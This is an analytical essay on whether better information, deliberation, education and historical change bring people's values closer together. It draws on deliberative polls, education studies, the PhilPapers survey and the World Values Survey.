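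A quarter of those who guessed put the foreign-born share above 35 per cent. The correction had no clearly larger effect on their attitudes than on other people's, though it should have if their attitudes had rested on the error. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that people may overestimate the number of immigrants because they already feel hostile or threatened.

These experiments measured policy opinions and predictions about immigrants, so they don't show that the hostility is a final end. It could rest on other beliefs. In *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2026) corrected beliefs about how much Mexican immigrants use welfare, a fact that bears more obviously on the policy. This also had only a muted effect on attitudes, which they connect with motivated reasoning and "shifting goalposts".

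Someone who drops the welfare objection and immediately finds another may be rationalising a dislike of foreigners, or may have had several reasons from the start. A person with three good reasons not to buy a house can reasonably still refuse to buy it when one of them turns out to be false. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter would have to ask for all of a person's reasons in advance and then correct every false one.

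Facts do change opinions on some issues. In *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, Gilens (2001) used surveys and randomised experiments to show that many Americans held political views they would not have held if they had known certain facts, such as whether crime was rising or how much of the federal budget went to foreign aid. These too were views about policy. The cost of foreign aid presumably matters a great deal to someone who objects to aid because of its cost, whereas the exact number of immigrants may matter little to most people who object to immigration.

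### Simulating an informed public

Correcting facts one at a time is slow, so political scientists have also tried to estimate what the public would think if everyone knew a lot about politics. They start with a survey that includes a quiz. Let *K* be a person's score, from 0 (nothing right) to 1 (everything right), and let *X* be a demographic trait, such as 0 for people without a degree and 1 for graduates. They fit the equation

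*y* = *a* + *bK* + *cX* + *dKX*

to people's opinions, with more traits in practice. They then set *K* to 1 for everybody, leave each person's demographic traits alone, and work out the opinion that the equation predicts. A graduate's simulated opinion thus comes mainly from graduates who did well on the quiz.

The last term determines how the gap between groups changes with knowledge. When both groups have the same knowledge, the gap is *c* + *dK*, so learning narrows it if *d* has the opposite sign to *c* (and isn't too large) and widens it if the signs match. Unequal knowledge can also create a gap by itself. Suppose support for a policy is 30 + 50*K* in both groups, but one averages 0.6 on the quiz and the other 0.2. Their support is 60 and 40, and at full knowledge both would be at 80. If support in the second group were instead 30 + 10*K*, it would be 32 now and 40 at full knowledge,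 so full information would widen the gap from 28 points to 40.

Both patterns are possible, and only data can show which holds for a given issue. Simulations using American election surveys from 1988 and 1992 suggest that a fully informed public would be more progressive on some issues and more conservative on others. These results describe average opinion, which can shift a lot whether the groups come together or grow apart.

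The method also has a serious weakness, because quiz scores may reflect traits the survey didn't measure. Two nurses of the same age, income and race may score differently because one grew up in a family that argued about politics, or has more patience with abstract questions. If those traits also affect her opinions, the simulation will predict a change that learning would not produce. Adding more demographic traits to the equation helps only if they account for such differences.

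Gilens's experiments avoid this problem because he randomly assigned who would learn the fact. He also found that general political knowledge does not adequately capture the effect of knowing facts about a particular policy, so a perfect quiz score may not be a good measure of whether someone is informed about foreign aid. Such a score is even further from the full and vivid information Brandt had in mind.

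### A weekend of discussion in Dallas

In September 2019, 523 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in a Dallas hotel discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. The event, America in One Room, was a "deliberative poll", in which participants read balanced briefing materials, talked in moderated groups of about 13, and questioned experts who disagreed with one another. Nobody asked them to reach a consensus. Before and after the event, they privately rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour), and a control group of 844 people who stayed at home answered the same questions.

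*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) focuses on 26 proposals that had sharply divided the parties. Democrats and Republicans moved closer on 22 of them. The table gives average ratings before and after the weekend for five of the 26.

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
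| Keep protecting immigrants brought illegally as children | 8.74 → 9.25 | 4.64 → 6.11 | 4.10 → 3.14 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.94 | 3.5 → 2.96 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

Both parties moved in the same direction on all five proposals, much as Coppock would predict. On the first four, the gap between them narrowed because the party with further to go moved more, as the variance condition requires. On the Green New Deal, Republicans were already opposed and moved slightly more than Democrats, so the gap grew a little.

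Some narrowing is automatic, since a person who starts at 0 or 10 can only move inwards. But the control group hardly changed, and Fishkin and colleagues found significant depolarisation on 20 of the 26 proposals even after allowing for the control group. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 less polarised proposals. Deliberation therefore seems to reduce large partisan gaps more reliably than it produces agreement in general.

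Reading alone would probably not have done this. Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier events in which researchers studied the parts of the process separately and found little or no change among people who only received information. Discussion may supply better information, because people can ask about whatever worries them, and it may also change what they care about.

The participants rated policies, not final ends, but their reasons give some hint of whether their ends changed too. Democrats who became less supportive of the economic proposals worried about the national debt and about imposing one minimum wage on places with very different conditions. These worries are mostly beliefs about consequences. In the immigration discussions, many people talked about relatives or acquaintances without legal status. A Republican whose views softened after hearing such a story may have learned something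 about immigrants' lives, or may have begun to give their welfare more weight, which Stevenson would have called persuasion.

The changes in policy opinion mostly didn't last. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) combined each person's answers to the 26 polarised questions into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). Among people in the broad middle of the scale, those who started on the conservative side moved left over the weekend, and those who started on the liberal side moved right. By July 2020 they had largely moved back. The average score on immigration fell from 4.34 to 3.17 in Dallas and then rose to 4.01. The long-term effects on policy opinions, measured against the control group, seem to have disappeared, but participants remained more engaged in politics.

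Fishkin and colleagues reply that a deliberative poll is meant to find out what the public thinks while the arguments are fresh, and that memories naturally fade once people return to their usual friends and news. That is a fair defence of the poll as advice to governments, but it is less helpful to someone who hopes that discussion will give people the same ends, because an end that a person drops on returning home was either never hers or not very secure. An automated moderator can now run large numbers of small video discussions, so future participants might go home to friends who have heard the same arguments, and the changes might last longer.

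### Agreeing on what the issue is

People can also come to agree on what they are arguing about without agreeing on the answer. List, Luskin and colleagues looked for this in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), using nine earlier deliberative polls in Texas, Connecticut, Australia and Britain in which participants had ranked options on 13 issues.

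Suppose people are choosing between coal, natural gas and wind power. After some discussion, they may all see the choice as a trade-off between cost and the environment, and place the options on a line from coal, which is cheap and dirty, through gas to wind, which is clean and expensive. Someone who cares most about the environment will rank wind first, gas second and coal last, and someone who cares most about cost will do the reverse. They disagree about what to build, but both rankings are single-peaked, meaning that each person likes an option less the further it is along the line from her favourite.

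If everyone's rankings are single-peaked on the same line, majority votes can't go round in a circle where coal beats gas, gas beats wind and wind beats coal. The middle voter's favorite option will beat every other. So a group can reach a stable decision without anyone changing their ends.

List and colleagues measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a single line. That share rose by an average of ten percentage points. It rose most among the participants who knew most by the end, which suggests that they weren't just copying politicians. The share did not rise on average for the three issues that had already received the most public attention, including whether Australia should become a republic.

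List and colleagues measured agreement on the answer as the chance that two participants picked at random have the same favourite. It rose on only four of the 13 issues. In a poll for CPL, a Texas electricity company, 68 per cent of those with a favourite policy initially wanted new wind or solar plants. Afterwards only 16 per cent did, while 47 per cent preferred conservation and 30 per cent fossil fuels. The chance that two participants had the same favourite fell from 49 to 34 per cent, although more participants' rankings now fitted a common line.

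Most of these rankings were of policies, but participants in three of the Texas polls also ranked broader goals, such as low cost, a clean environment and a reliable supply. This is the closest any of these studies came to measuring ends. Agreement on the most important goal rose slightly in one poll and fell slightly in the other two.

The CPL participants' goals also changed. Before the discussion, 45 per cent put "using renewable resources" first and 14 per cent put environmental quality first. Afterwards, 27 per cent put renewable resources first and 34 per cent put environmental quality first. Most people presumably want renewable energy for the sake of the environment, so perhaps some participants had ranked a means first and, after learning about alternatives such as conservation, ranked the end, environmental quality, first instead. If so, their final ends may not have changed.

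## What education does to values

Many people spend ten or more years at school, far longer than three days in a Dallas hotel. If knowledge and reasoning make people's ends converge, the effect should be visible among educated people. But schools can also make pupils alike by teaching them all the same values, so similarity among educated people supports the convergence assumption only if their education didn't supply the ends they came to share.

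### What unbiased education could mean

An unbiased education might teach only facts, present rival ends evenly, or train people to reason and let them choose their own ends.

Suppose a teacher has one hour for a lesson about meat and decides to stick to facts. She could talk about protein, the price of beef, farmers' livelihoods or how pigs live on factory farms. Pupils who heard about the pigs would probably leave with different opinions from pupils who heard about protein. In terms of the expected-utility model, she changes only their beliefs, but she decides which outcomes they have beliefs about. No school has time to teach every fact, so somebody has to judge which ones matter. Philosophers disagree about whether even science could do without such judgements. In a 2020 survey, about 44 per cent said ideal scientific reasoning must be sensitive to values other than those concerned with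 knowledge, 18 per cent said it can't be, and 31 per cent said it could go either way (Bourget and Chalmers 2023, *Philosophers on Philosophy*).

A balanced course on what people owe to family and to strangers would present the case for favouring family and the case for giving everyone's interests equal weight. It would probably omit the case for enslaving strangers. Few parents would complain, but leaving it out is still a moral judgement. Balance also suits some ends better than others. Presenting a religion as one option among several fits the view that people should choose their own way of life, but parents who consider faith a duty may object, even if the teacher describes their religion accurately.

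Training in reasoning is not fully neutral, even if a teacher only shows pupils how to spot a contradiction and doesn't tell them what to want. There is often more than one way to remove a contradiction, as with Hubin's point that a set of desires can have several admissible successors. A teacher who keeps asking what the relevant difference is between a friend and a stranger nudges pupils towards giving both equal weight, while one who keeps asking whether they would really treat a friend like that nudges them towards favouring friends. Learning to question custom is also not neutral for someone who values obedience to elders for its own sake.

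Not all teaching is propaganda, and a school that hides evidence and punishes dissent biases its pupils far more than one that does neither. But none of the three methods is neutral enough for agreement among its graduates to show, by itself, what information and reasoning alone lead people to want.

### Selection and effect

In many rich countries, graduates have more liberal views than other people on subjects such as gender and immigration, although Hanel and colleagues found that education groups overlap by 96 per cent on average. Simon (2022), in *Demystifying the link between higher education and liberal values*, distinguishes three explanations. Some families may raise children who are both more liberal and more likely to apply to university. Graduates' later jobs and friends may shape their views, for example because graduates face less competition from low-skilled migrants. Or university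 itself may make people more liberal.

Simon compared British siblings, using household surveys from 1994 to 2020. The idea is easiest to see in a simplified equation for a person's attitude:

*y* = *βD* + *f* + *e*

Here *D* is 1 for graduates and 0 for everyone else, *f* is the effect of the upbringing that siblings share, and *e* is everything else. Subtracting a non-graduate's score from a graduate sibling's score removes *f* and leaves *β*, the effect of the degree, plus any difference in *e*.

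This comparison reduced the apparent effect of a degree on cultural attitudes by at least 70 per cent. The direct effect was small and not always liberal. PoliticsHome's *The professor will see you now* reports that Simon found university made people slightly less green and more right-wing about the economy.

Comparing siblings can still misstate the effect of a degree. The sibling who goes to university may already have been more liberal at 15, which would exaggerate the effect, or may make the other sibling more liberal, which would mask it. Ralph Scott used a different method, with data from the British Cohort Study, and found that a degree reduces authoritarianism, as Times Higher Education reports. His estimates were also small, and he too found a shift to the right on economics.

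American evidence suggests that education's effect on values depends on what students study. *College and the "Culture War"* (Broćić and Miles, 2021) used a survey that followed teenagers aged 13 to 17 from 2002–03 until 2012–13. For most students, higher education increased concern for others and reduced concern for social order. It also made them more certain that there are definite rights and wrongs, although conservative critics have long accused universities of teaching relativism.

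The changes were largest among students of the humanities, arts and social sciences, and among those who went on to graduate study. If better reasoning fully explained the changes, one might expect engineers to change as much. The pattern fits better with students absorbing their field's norms, though people also choose fields that suit their values. Broćić and Miles had detailed data on family background, but Simon argues that surveys never measure all the relevant differences between families.

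### Longer schooling and religion

Governments create something closer to an experiment when they raise the school-leaving age, because people can't choose when they were born. Mocan and Pogorelova (2014), in *Compulsory Schooling Laws and Formation of Beliefs*, studied reforms in 11 European countries, mostly from the 1960s and 1970s. They compared people born up to four years before the first affected cohort with people born up to four years after it. In its simplest form, the calculation is

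effect of one year of school = change in the outcome ÷ change in average years of schooling.

Mocan and Pogorelova found that an extra year of schooling reduced the shares of people who pray daily and attend services weekly by about 10 percentage points each. They based these estimates on reforms that required people to stay in school longer. For example, if a reform added 0.3 years of schooling on average and the share who pray daily fell by 3 points, the estimated effect of a full year would be 10 points. More schooling also made people less likely to believe in lucky charms or consult horoscopes. The estimates assume that the reforms affected religion only through schooling, and they describe people who stayed in school because the law required it. People who would have gone to university anyway might have reacted differently.

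Studies elsewhere mostly also find that education makes people less religious, but the effects vary. In *The Effect of Education on Religion*, Hungerman finds that an extra year of school made Canadians 4 percentage points less likely to identify with any religious tradition. Dong and Liang (2019), in *Has education led to secularization?*, estimate that each year of schooling reduced religious belief in China by 1.5 per cent. After Turkey raised compulsory schooling from five years to eight in 1997, more girls completed eight years and girls became less religious later in life, but *Does Education Affect Religiosity?* finds neither change among boys. Purzycki and Bendixen, in *Material insecurity and religiosity*, conclude from their own data that education has no general or reliable effect on religiosity.

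What schools teach matters, as well as how many years people attend. German states stopped requiring religious education at different times, and *Can Schools Change Religious Attitudes?* uses those dates to compare pupils. Pupils affected by the change grew up to pray less, go to church less and have more equal gender roles. Their ethical and political values otherwise did not change measurably. This is some evidence that moral views people once learned alongside religion can outlast it. Sobel's remarks about religious authority gave reason to doubt that they could.

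### China's new textbooks

Between 2004 and 2010, China introduced new school textbooks province by province, with the explicit aim of shaping young people's ideology. *Curriculum and ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) compared government documents about the reform with the attitudes of students who had used the books, drawing on a survey of 2,000 students at Peking University. Because provinces switched in different years, some students of the same age had used the old books and others the new ones. This let the researchers separate the effect of the books from lasting differences between provinces and from nationwide changes.

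The reform often worked as the government intended. Students who had used the new books trusted officials more, were more sceptical of free markets, and viewed democracy and political participation differently. The evidence on whether they also behaved differently was mixed. They attended one of China's best universities, so academic ability evidently didn't stop the curriculum from influencing people. The economist Chris Blattman commented that the Chinese were only refining what Americans and Europeans had done for decades.

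Trust in officials is largely a belief about how officials behave, so the textbooks may not have changed anyone's final ends. But the study shows that people can come to agree because somebody chose what they would read. A government with other aims could presumably have used the same schools to get people to agree on something else.

### Harmless offences in Brazil and the United States

Educated people in different countries sometimes resemble one another more than they resemble their neighbours. For *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) interviewed 360 adults and children in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, Recife in the poor north-east and Porto Alegre in the richer south. In each city, they compared university students with poorer adults, and children at private schools with children at public ones.

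The interviewers told stories about acts that were offensive but apparently hurt nobody. In one, a woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans her bathroom with it. In another, a family eats its dog after a car kills it.

Haidt and his colleagues made the acts harmless because of an earlier dispute. In 1987, Richard Shweder and two colleagues reported that people in the Indian town of Bhubaneswar treated many customs about food and dress as universal moral rules, including a rule that widows must not eat fish. Elliot Turiel and other critics replied that people there believed fish would arouse a widow's sexual appetite and lead her to offend her dead husband's spirit. If so, Indians and Americans disagreed about the effects of eating fish, much as in Duncker's examples. Haidt and his colleagues therefore asked whether the act in each story hurt anyone, as well as whether it would be wrong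 even in a country where it was customary.

The table gives the average percentage of stories that adults judged universally wrong. The last two columns count only the cases where the person called the act harmless but said it would bother them.

| City | Poorer adults | Students | Poorer adults, harmless cases only | Students, harmless cases only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recife | 70 | 26 | 76 | 33 |
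| Porto Alegre | 64 | 29 | 79 | 28 |
| Philadelphia | 63 | 14 | 60 | 10 |

Different beliefs about harm don't explain the gap, since it remains in the last two columns. The students also felt disgust. Those in Philadelphia said that 65 per cent of the acts would bother them, compared with 61 per cent for poorer adults in Recife. But they didn't think their disgust made an act wrong. When they explained their verdicts, 59 per cent of their reasons were about harm, rights or freedom, compared with 16 per cent among their poorer neighbours.

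A believer in convergence could say that education taught the students to tell the disgusting from the immoral, and that they then reached the same conclusion in all three cities. The children's answers are consistent with this. Private-school children judged 82 per cent of the stories universally wrong in Recife but 25 per cent in Philadelphia, a gap of 57 points, while the gap among students was 12 points. Growing up in a well-off family was apparently not enough to make people in Recife permissive, so something that happens after the age of 12 may do so. But the students were different people from the children and heard slightly different stories, and those who reached university may have been unusual to begin with.

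The rival explanation is that universities in all three cities taught a Western morality of individual choice. The students would then agree because they had attended similar institutions, just as Chinese students agreed because they had read the same books. Separating the two explanations would require highly educated people whose schooling owed little to the West. In Bhubaneswar, Brahmins, members of a traditionally learned caste, treated customs about food and dress as universal obligations, just as low-caste people did. That slightly favours the rival explanation, though caste is a crude substitute for education. Cappelen and colleagues' finding that graduates in rich Western countries give more to strangers, while those in poorer countries give less, also slightly favours it.

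The study also can't separate the effect of education from those of wealth, religion or race. In Philadelphia, all the students were white and all the poorer adults were black. Everyone in the Porto Alegre sample was white, so race can't explain the gap there, but wealth or religion still could. The results better support another conclusion that Haidt and colleagues draw, that research on university students exaggerates how alike cultures are. The many surveys of values that rely on students should therefore be read with caution.

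### Kohlberg's stages

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg held that moral development has six stages and that everyone goes through them in the same order, though many people stop early. He gave people dilemmas, such as whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and scored their reasons rather than their answers. People first think about punishment and their own interests, then about others' approval and the law, and finally about a social contract and universal principles of justice.

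Broćić and Miles cite studies in which higher education moved students away from self-interest and blind loyalty to norms, and towards universal principles. In 1985, John Snarey reviewed 45 studies of Kohlberg's stages of moral development, conducted in 27 countries. He found that people nearly everywhere went through the earlier stages in roughly the expected order, but the highest stages were rare and were missing from traditional village societies.

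Either villagers reason less well about morality, or the scoring gives credit for only some kinds of good reasoning. Snarey thought the scoring missed principles based on communal solidarity. Shweder's criticism is broader. He distinguishes an ethics of autonomy (harm and rights) from an ethics of community (duty and roles) and an ethics of divinity (purity). Someone can reason carefully about what a son owes his dead mother and still sound merely conventional to a researcher who looks for rights. If Shweder is right, Kohlberg's top stages describe the ideals of one tradition, and people reach them by being educated in it.

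Even if Kohlberg was right about the stages, reaching the same stage would not give people the same ends. The stages describe the form of a person's reasoning, and two people who both reason from universal principles can disagree about whether Heinz should steal the drug. Smith's two philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, would presumably both score at the highest stage.

### Teaching the ethics of eating meat

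Most studies of education can't identify which lesson changed people's minds. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, tested a single lesson in a controlled trial. They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or, as a control, charitable giving. Students read an article on their topic, could watch a related video, and discussed the topic for 50 minutes in a group with a teaching assistant.

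Afterwards, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the control group, according to UC Riverside (2020). Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior* reports preliminary results in which meat also fell from 52 to 45 per cent of the meat group's spending on campus meal plans, with no sign of a rebound in the two months of data. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) also found that students ate less meat in a second study, of 730 people.

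This is good evidence that a short class can affect what people do, at least for a while. But eating meat is an atypical moral question. The researchers chose it partly because students' opinions about it vary and change easily, and partly because philosophers broadly agree that the average North American should eat less factory-farmed meat. A class on abortion might have influenced far fewer people.

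The class also didn't bring the students closer to agreement. Two students picked at random from the control group had a 41 per cent chance of disagreeing about whether eating factory-farmed meat is unethical. In the meat group, the chance was 49 per cent, because the class had moved students towards a minority view and left the group almost evenly split. More teaching might eventually have produced a large majority, but the trial provides no evidence either way.

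As with the voters in Dallas, the trial doesn't show whether the students who changed their minds had learned new facts or come to care more about animals.

### Professional philosophers

If training in moral reasoning led people to agree, agreement should be clearest among professional philosophers. Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 of them to take the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, and 1,785 completed it.

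One question, which allowed more than one answer, was about the main theories of right and wrong. About 32 per cent of respondents accepted or leaned towards deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even if they would do more good than harm. 31 per cent favoured consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results, and 37 per cent favoured virtue ethics, which starts from what a good person is like. Among philosophers who chose exactly one of the three, two picked at random would agree only 34 per cent of the time, close to the 33 per cent minimum possible with three options.

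Views showed no sign of converging over time either. In departments comparable to those in a 2009 survey, support for deontology alone fell from 26 to 23 per cent and for consequentialism alone from 24 to 21 per cent, while virtue ethics stayed at 18 per cent. The share who skipped the question or gave some other answer, such as a combination of theories, rose from 32 to 38 per cent.

Philosophers agree much more about some cases. About 82 per cent consider first-trimester abortion permissible in ordinary circumstances, and 75 per cent consider capital punishment impermissible. They divide almost evenly on eating meat, with 48 per cent accepting it and 45 per cent favouring vegetarianism or veganism.

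Selection may explain some of the agreement. Two thirds of the respondents were atheists, and belief in God correlated strongly (0.65) with thinking abortion impermissible. Among specialists in the philosophy of religion, 78 per cent believed in God, compared with 17 per cent of other philosophers. It seems more likely that believers are drawn to the subject than that studying the arguments converts people.

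Training also doesn't remove influences that should be irrelevant, such as the order of questions. Respondents to the survey considered whether to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, and whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that would otherwise kill five. Among philosophers who took a side on the first question, 89 per cent would divert the trolley when the questions came in one order, and 78 per cent when they came in the other. Idealised desires are supposed to be free of such effects, but even philosophers, who are among the most practised moral reasoners, show them.

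Philosophers may be a hard test of agreement because they build careers by disagreeing, and a paper that endorses what everyone already thinks is difficult to publish. A deontologist and a consequentialist may also want much the same things and differ mainly over why lying is wrong. But most respondents worked in the same English-language analytic tradition and had read many of the same books, which should have made agreement easier. Many may not expect to agree anyway, since 70 per cent think two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree.

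## Whether history has brought values closer together

Professional philosophers' views moved no closer together between 2009 and 2020, but eleven years may be too short to judge by. People who expect values to converge usually have centuries in mind, and over centuries most of the world has stopped defending slavery, judicial torture and wars of conquest. That history supports the convergence assumption only if values became more alike and better information or reasoning caused the change.

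### The argument from past disputes

In *The Moral Problem*, Smith pointed out that disputes over workers' rights, women's rights and democracy had once seemed as hard to resolve as today's, and that moral argument had helped end them. He therefore expected argument to settle present disputes too. He thought the best explanation of the past agreements was that people were slowly discovering moral truths that are far from obvious. Smith has since given up the book's case for convergence, but others have made the historical argument with more evidence.

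In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Huemer (2016) argues that societies around the world have been moving towards liberalism for centuries. He defines liberalism broadly, as the view that people are moral equals, individuals deserve respect, and violence and coercion need a good reason. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Every country has outlawed slavery, which Aristotle defended. There were no real democracies in 1800, and now about half the world's countries are democratic. Huemer finds it hard to think of any issue on which attitudes have moved the other way.

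His explanation is that liberalism is correct and that people can, with difficulty, see this. At any time, a few people are slightly less biased than their contemporaries. They see a bit more of the truth, though not all of it, and they tend to be influential enough to persuade others. The next reformers start from there. For example, John Locke argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists, and once people had accepted that much, they could go on to accept tolerating atheists too.

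*Testing Moral Progress*, a post on Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, raises a simple objection. Convergence means that opinions vary less than they used to, and history may contain plenty of change without it. Huemer's own figures on democracy illustrate this. If no country was a democracy in 1800 and half are today, the chance that two randomly chosen countries differ on this has risen from zero to about one in two. Slavery supports his case better, since many societies once accepted it and no country's law now allows it.

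### Other ways of reaching agreement

Sobel argues that a historical case supports Smith only if people really converged, facts and logic brought them together, and they started from radically different cultures. The convergence assumption is more modest than Smith's claim, but it still requires that facts and logic caused the convergence. Smith also agreed with Derek Parfit that belief in God had held back moral reasoning, so it is awkward for him to rely on past agreements that rested on religion.

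People can come to agree for many reasons that have little to do with the merits of an argument. Hassan's *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* first cites the influence of eloquent or good-looking speakers and the fear of standing out. In a 1936 experiment by M. A. Sherif, people in a dark room saw a spot of light move in very different ways, but their judgements converged once they had to describe the movement to the group. Rulers can also make agreement advantageous. From the seventh century, Islamic states taxed non-Muslims, which gave them a reason to convert, and Danish nobles in the tenth century had political and economic reasons to adopt Christianity. The descendants of such converts may hold the new norms sincerely, even though their families were never persuaded by argument.

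Hassan thinks the mere possibility of such explanations defeats the historical argument. That seems too quick, because an explanation can have possible rivals and still be the best one. Huemer also argues that, although the needs of the Union army could explain the end of American slavery, it would be a remarkable coincidence if unrelated accidents had ended slavery everywhere and had also spread democracy and votes for women.

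Huemer counts many issues in many countries, but they amount to far fewer independent cases because the changes were related. Campaigners against slavery, against racism and for women's suffrage borrowed one another's appeals to rights. Governments negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights together in 1948, after experiencing the same war. Arguments against slavery also existed long before abolition, which seems to have succeeded when it did partly because wage labour offered an alternative.

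One cause may also explain much of the trend. Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, argues that most people dislike being abused by the powerful and resist when they can. On his account, early hunter-gatherers overthrew their dominant males and enforced equality among adult men. Farming brought hierarchy back, and the oppressed have resisted it ever since, but progress has been slow because a king with an army is harder to overthrow than one strong man. As societies become safer, people grow less used to cruelty and more easily upset by it, so empathy also leads them to oppose it. This would help explain growing concern for animals, which can't campaign for themselves.

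Cofnas's explanation is at least as good as Huemer's, and if it's right, much of the agreement is only about what each person wants for themselves. A serf and a colonial subject may each want to be rid of a master without caring about the other's freedom. Cofnas notes that hunter-gatherers who enforced equality at home were often violent towards outsiders. Empathy is different, because someone who comes to care about a stranger's pain for its own sake has a new final end. That change would support the convergence assumption if it came from learning what the stranger suffers, but not if it came merely from becoming more comfortable.

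Argument has probably helped bring values closer together too. Reformers often ask why only one group should have a right, and people who can't find a relevant difference between the groups sometimes agree to extend it. But taking the right away from everyone would be just as consistent, so consistency doesn't by itself explain why reform went in a liberal direction.

### Modernisation theory

Many social scientists explain the trend by economic development. Early modernisation theorists predicted that industry and global trade would make every society resemble the Western democracies. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart made the prediction depend on prosperity, arguing that as people become richer and more secure, they care less about obedience to the group and more about self-expression and personal choice. Christian Welzel calls the latter "emancipative values", and thinks that wealth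 and security encourage them and that they in turn encourage democracy.

*Testing Moral Progress* argues that an explanation based on wealth fits the evidence much better than the theory that the world is slowly learning moral truths. Huemer objects to one version of this explanation, that security itself makes people liberal, because past aristocrats were rich and secure and still oppressed everyone else. But a society's wealth can have effects that an individual's wealth doesn't. Hanson's blog gives the example of fertility, which is much lower in rich societies even when their rich and poor members have about the same number of children.

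If wealth had the same effect everywhere and every country became rich, values would eventually become more alike, though they might first grow further apart because countries become rich at different times. Some theorists do not expect values to converge. Shmuel Eisenstadt thought each society would modernise in its own way, and Samuel Huntington predicted new divisions between old religions and civilisations.

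Modernisation theory could be true without supporting the convergence assumption. People can become richer without becoming better informed, and if prosperity led everybody to value personal choice, a long depression might reverse the change without anyone having made a mistake. Prosperity would have made people's present ends more alike, but their idealised desires might still depend on how rich their idealised selves are.

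### Forty years of the World Values Survey

Seventy-six countries have taken part in the World Values Survey at least twice, and 40 of its questions about values appeared in all seven rounds. The answers come from 406,185 people between 1981 and 2022. To compare the questions, one can rescale every answer from 0 to 1 and take each country's average.

Two measures then show whether countries are moving apart. *Value variation* is the standard deviation of the country averages on one question. *Value distinctiveness* describes one country, and is its average distance from the middle of the world's range:

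*D*ᵢ = (1/40) Σⱼ |*n*ᵢⱼ − *m*ⱼ|

Here *n*ᵢⱼ is country *i*'s average on question *j*, and *m*ⱼ is the global median for that question. For example, in one round the median for hard work as a quality children should learn was 0.55 and Albania's average was 0.57, so the question added 0.02 to Albania's total before the division by 40.

Countries moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions, most of all on whether homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion are justifiable, and whether children should learn obedience. Between the first round and the last, the standard deviation between countries rose by 141 per cent for homosexuality, 94 per cent for prostitution, 61 per cent for euthanasia and 42 per cent for obedience.

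Most of this comes from a growing gap between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. When the survey first reached Australia and Pakistan, 39 per cent of Australians and 32 per cent of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the latest figures, 18 per cent of Australians and 49 per cent of Pakistanis did. Australia's average rating of divorce rose from 0.45 to 0.74, and Pakistan's from 0.10 to 0.15.

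The size of the percentages is somewhat uncertain because far fewer countries took part in the first round than in later ones, and newcomers can increase the spread even if nobody changes their mind. But the divergence also appears among the 18 countries that took part at least five times, and in a fixed group of 33 countries followed from the 1990s to the 2010s. It is small when averaged over all 40 questions, with distinctiveness rising by about 0.003 per round, or less than 0.02 over the whole period, on a scale from 0 to 1.

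The divergence has also slowed. Countries in the fixed group became more distinctive between the 1990s and the 2000s, with no significant change after that. For the seven most divergent questions, variation rose mainly over the first five rounds and then levelled off.

Neighbouring countries have grown more similar in their values. The standardised association between geographic closeness and similarity of values rose from 0.16 in the first round to 0.35 in the last. Countries with similar religions also tend to have similar values, even after allowing for wealth and location, which fits Huntington's prediction fairly well. Wealth has been the strongest predictor of similarity over the whole period, as Inglehart would expect.

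Within countries there was no general trend. People's values became more alike in some countries and less alike in others. Countries whose citizens agree on values tend to differ more from the rest of the world. Sweden and Norway have a broad consensus on divorce and abortion, and China and Ghana have a consensus on other values. Divided countries such as India and South Africa look more typical, partly because opposing views cancel out in the national average.

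Forty questions can't cover everything people value, and a different set might show a different trend. The samples may miss some groups, such as indigenous peoples. The four decades after 1981 may be unusual, since they followed decolonisation and included the end of the Cold War. Six of the seven questions where answers diverged most call for moral verdicts, which depend on beliefs as well as ends.

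### Moving the same way and further apart

Canada and Hong Kong both became more accepting of homosexuality between about 2000 and 2020. Canada's average rose from 0.49 to 0.74 and Hong Kong's from 0.29 to 0.44. Each average rose by about half, and so did the gap between them, from 0.20 to 0.30. Whether the two places came closer to sharing a view therefore depends on whether we judge by the direction of change or by the size of the gap.

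Hong Kong and Canada did converge on another value, responsibility. The share of people who named it as an important quality in a child rose from 19 to 52 per cent in Hong Kong and fell from 53 to 47 per cent in Canada. The gap shrank from 34 points to 5, mostly because of the rise in Hong Kong.

More recent figures show the same mixture. Pew Research Center asked about several moral issues in 22 countries in both 2013 and 2025. In half of the countries, a smaller share of people said divorce was wrong in 2025 than in 2013. Condemnation of homosexuality and abortion also fell in several countries, while the results for contraception, affairs, alcohol and gambling were mixed.

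| Percentage who call divorce wrong | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 59 | 30 |
| Nigeria | 61 | 55 |
| India | 53 | 65 |

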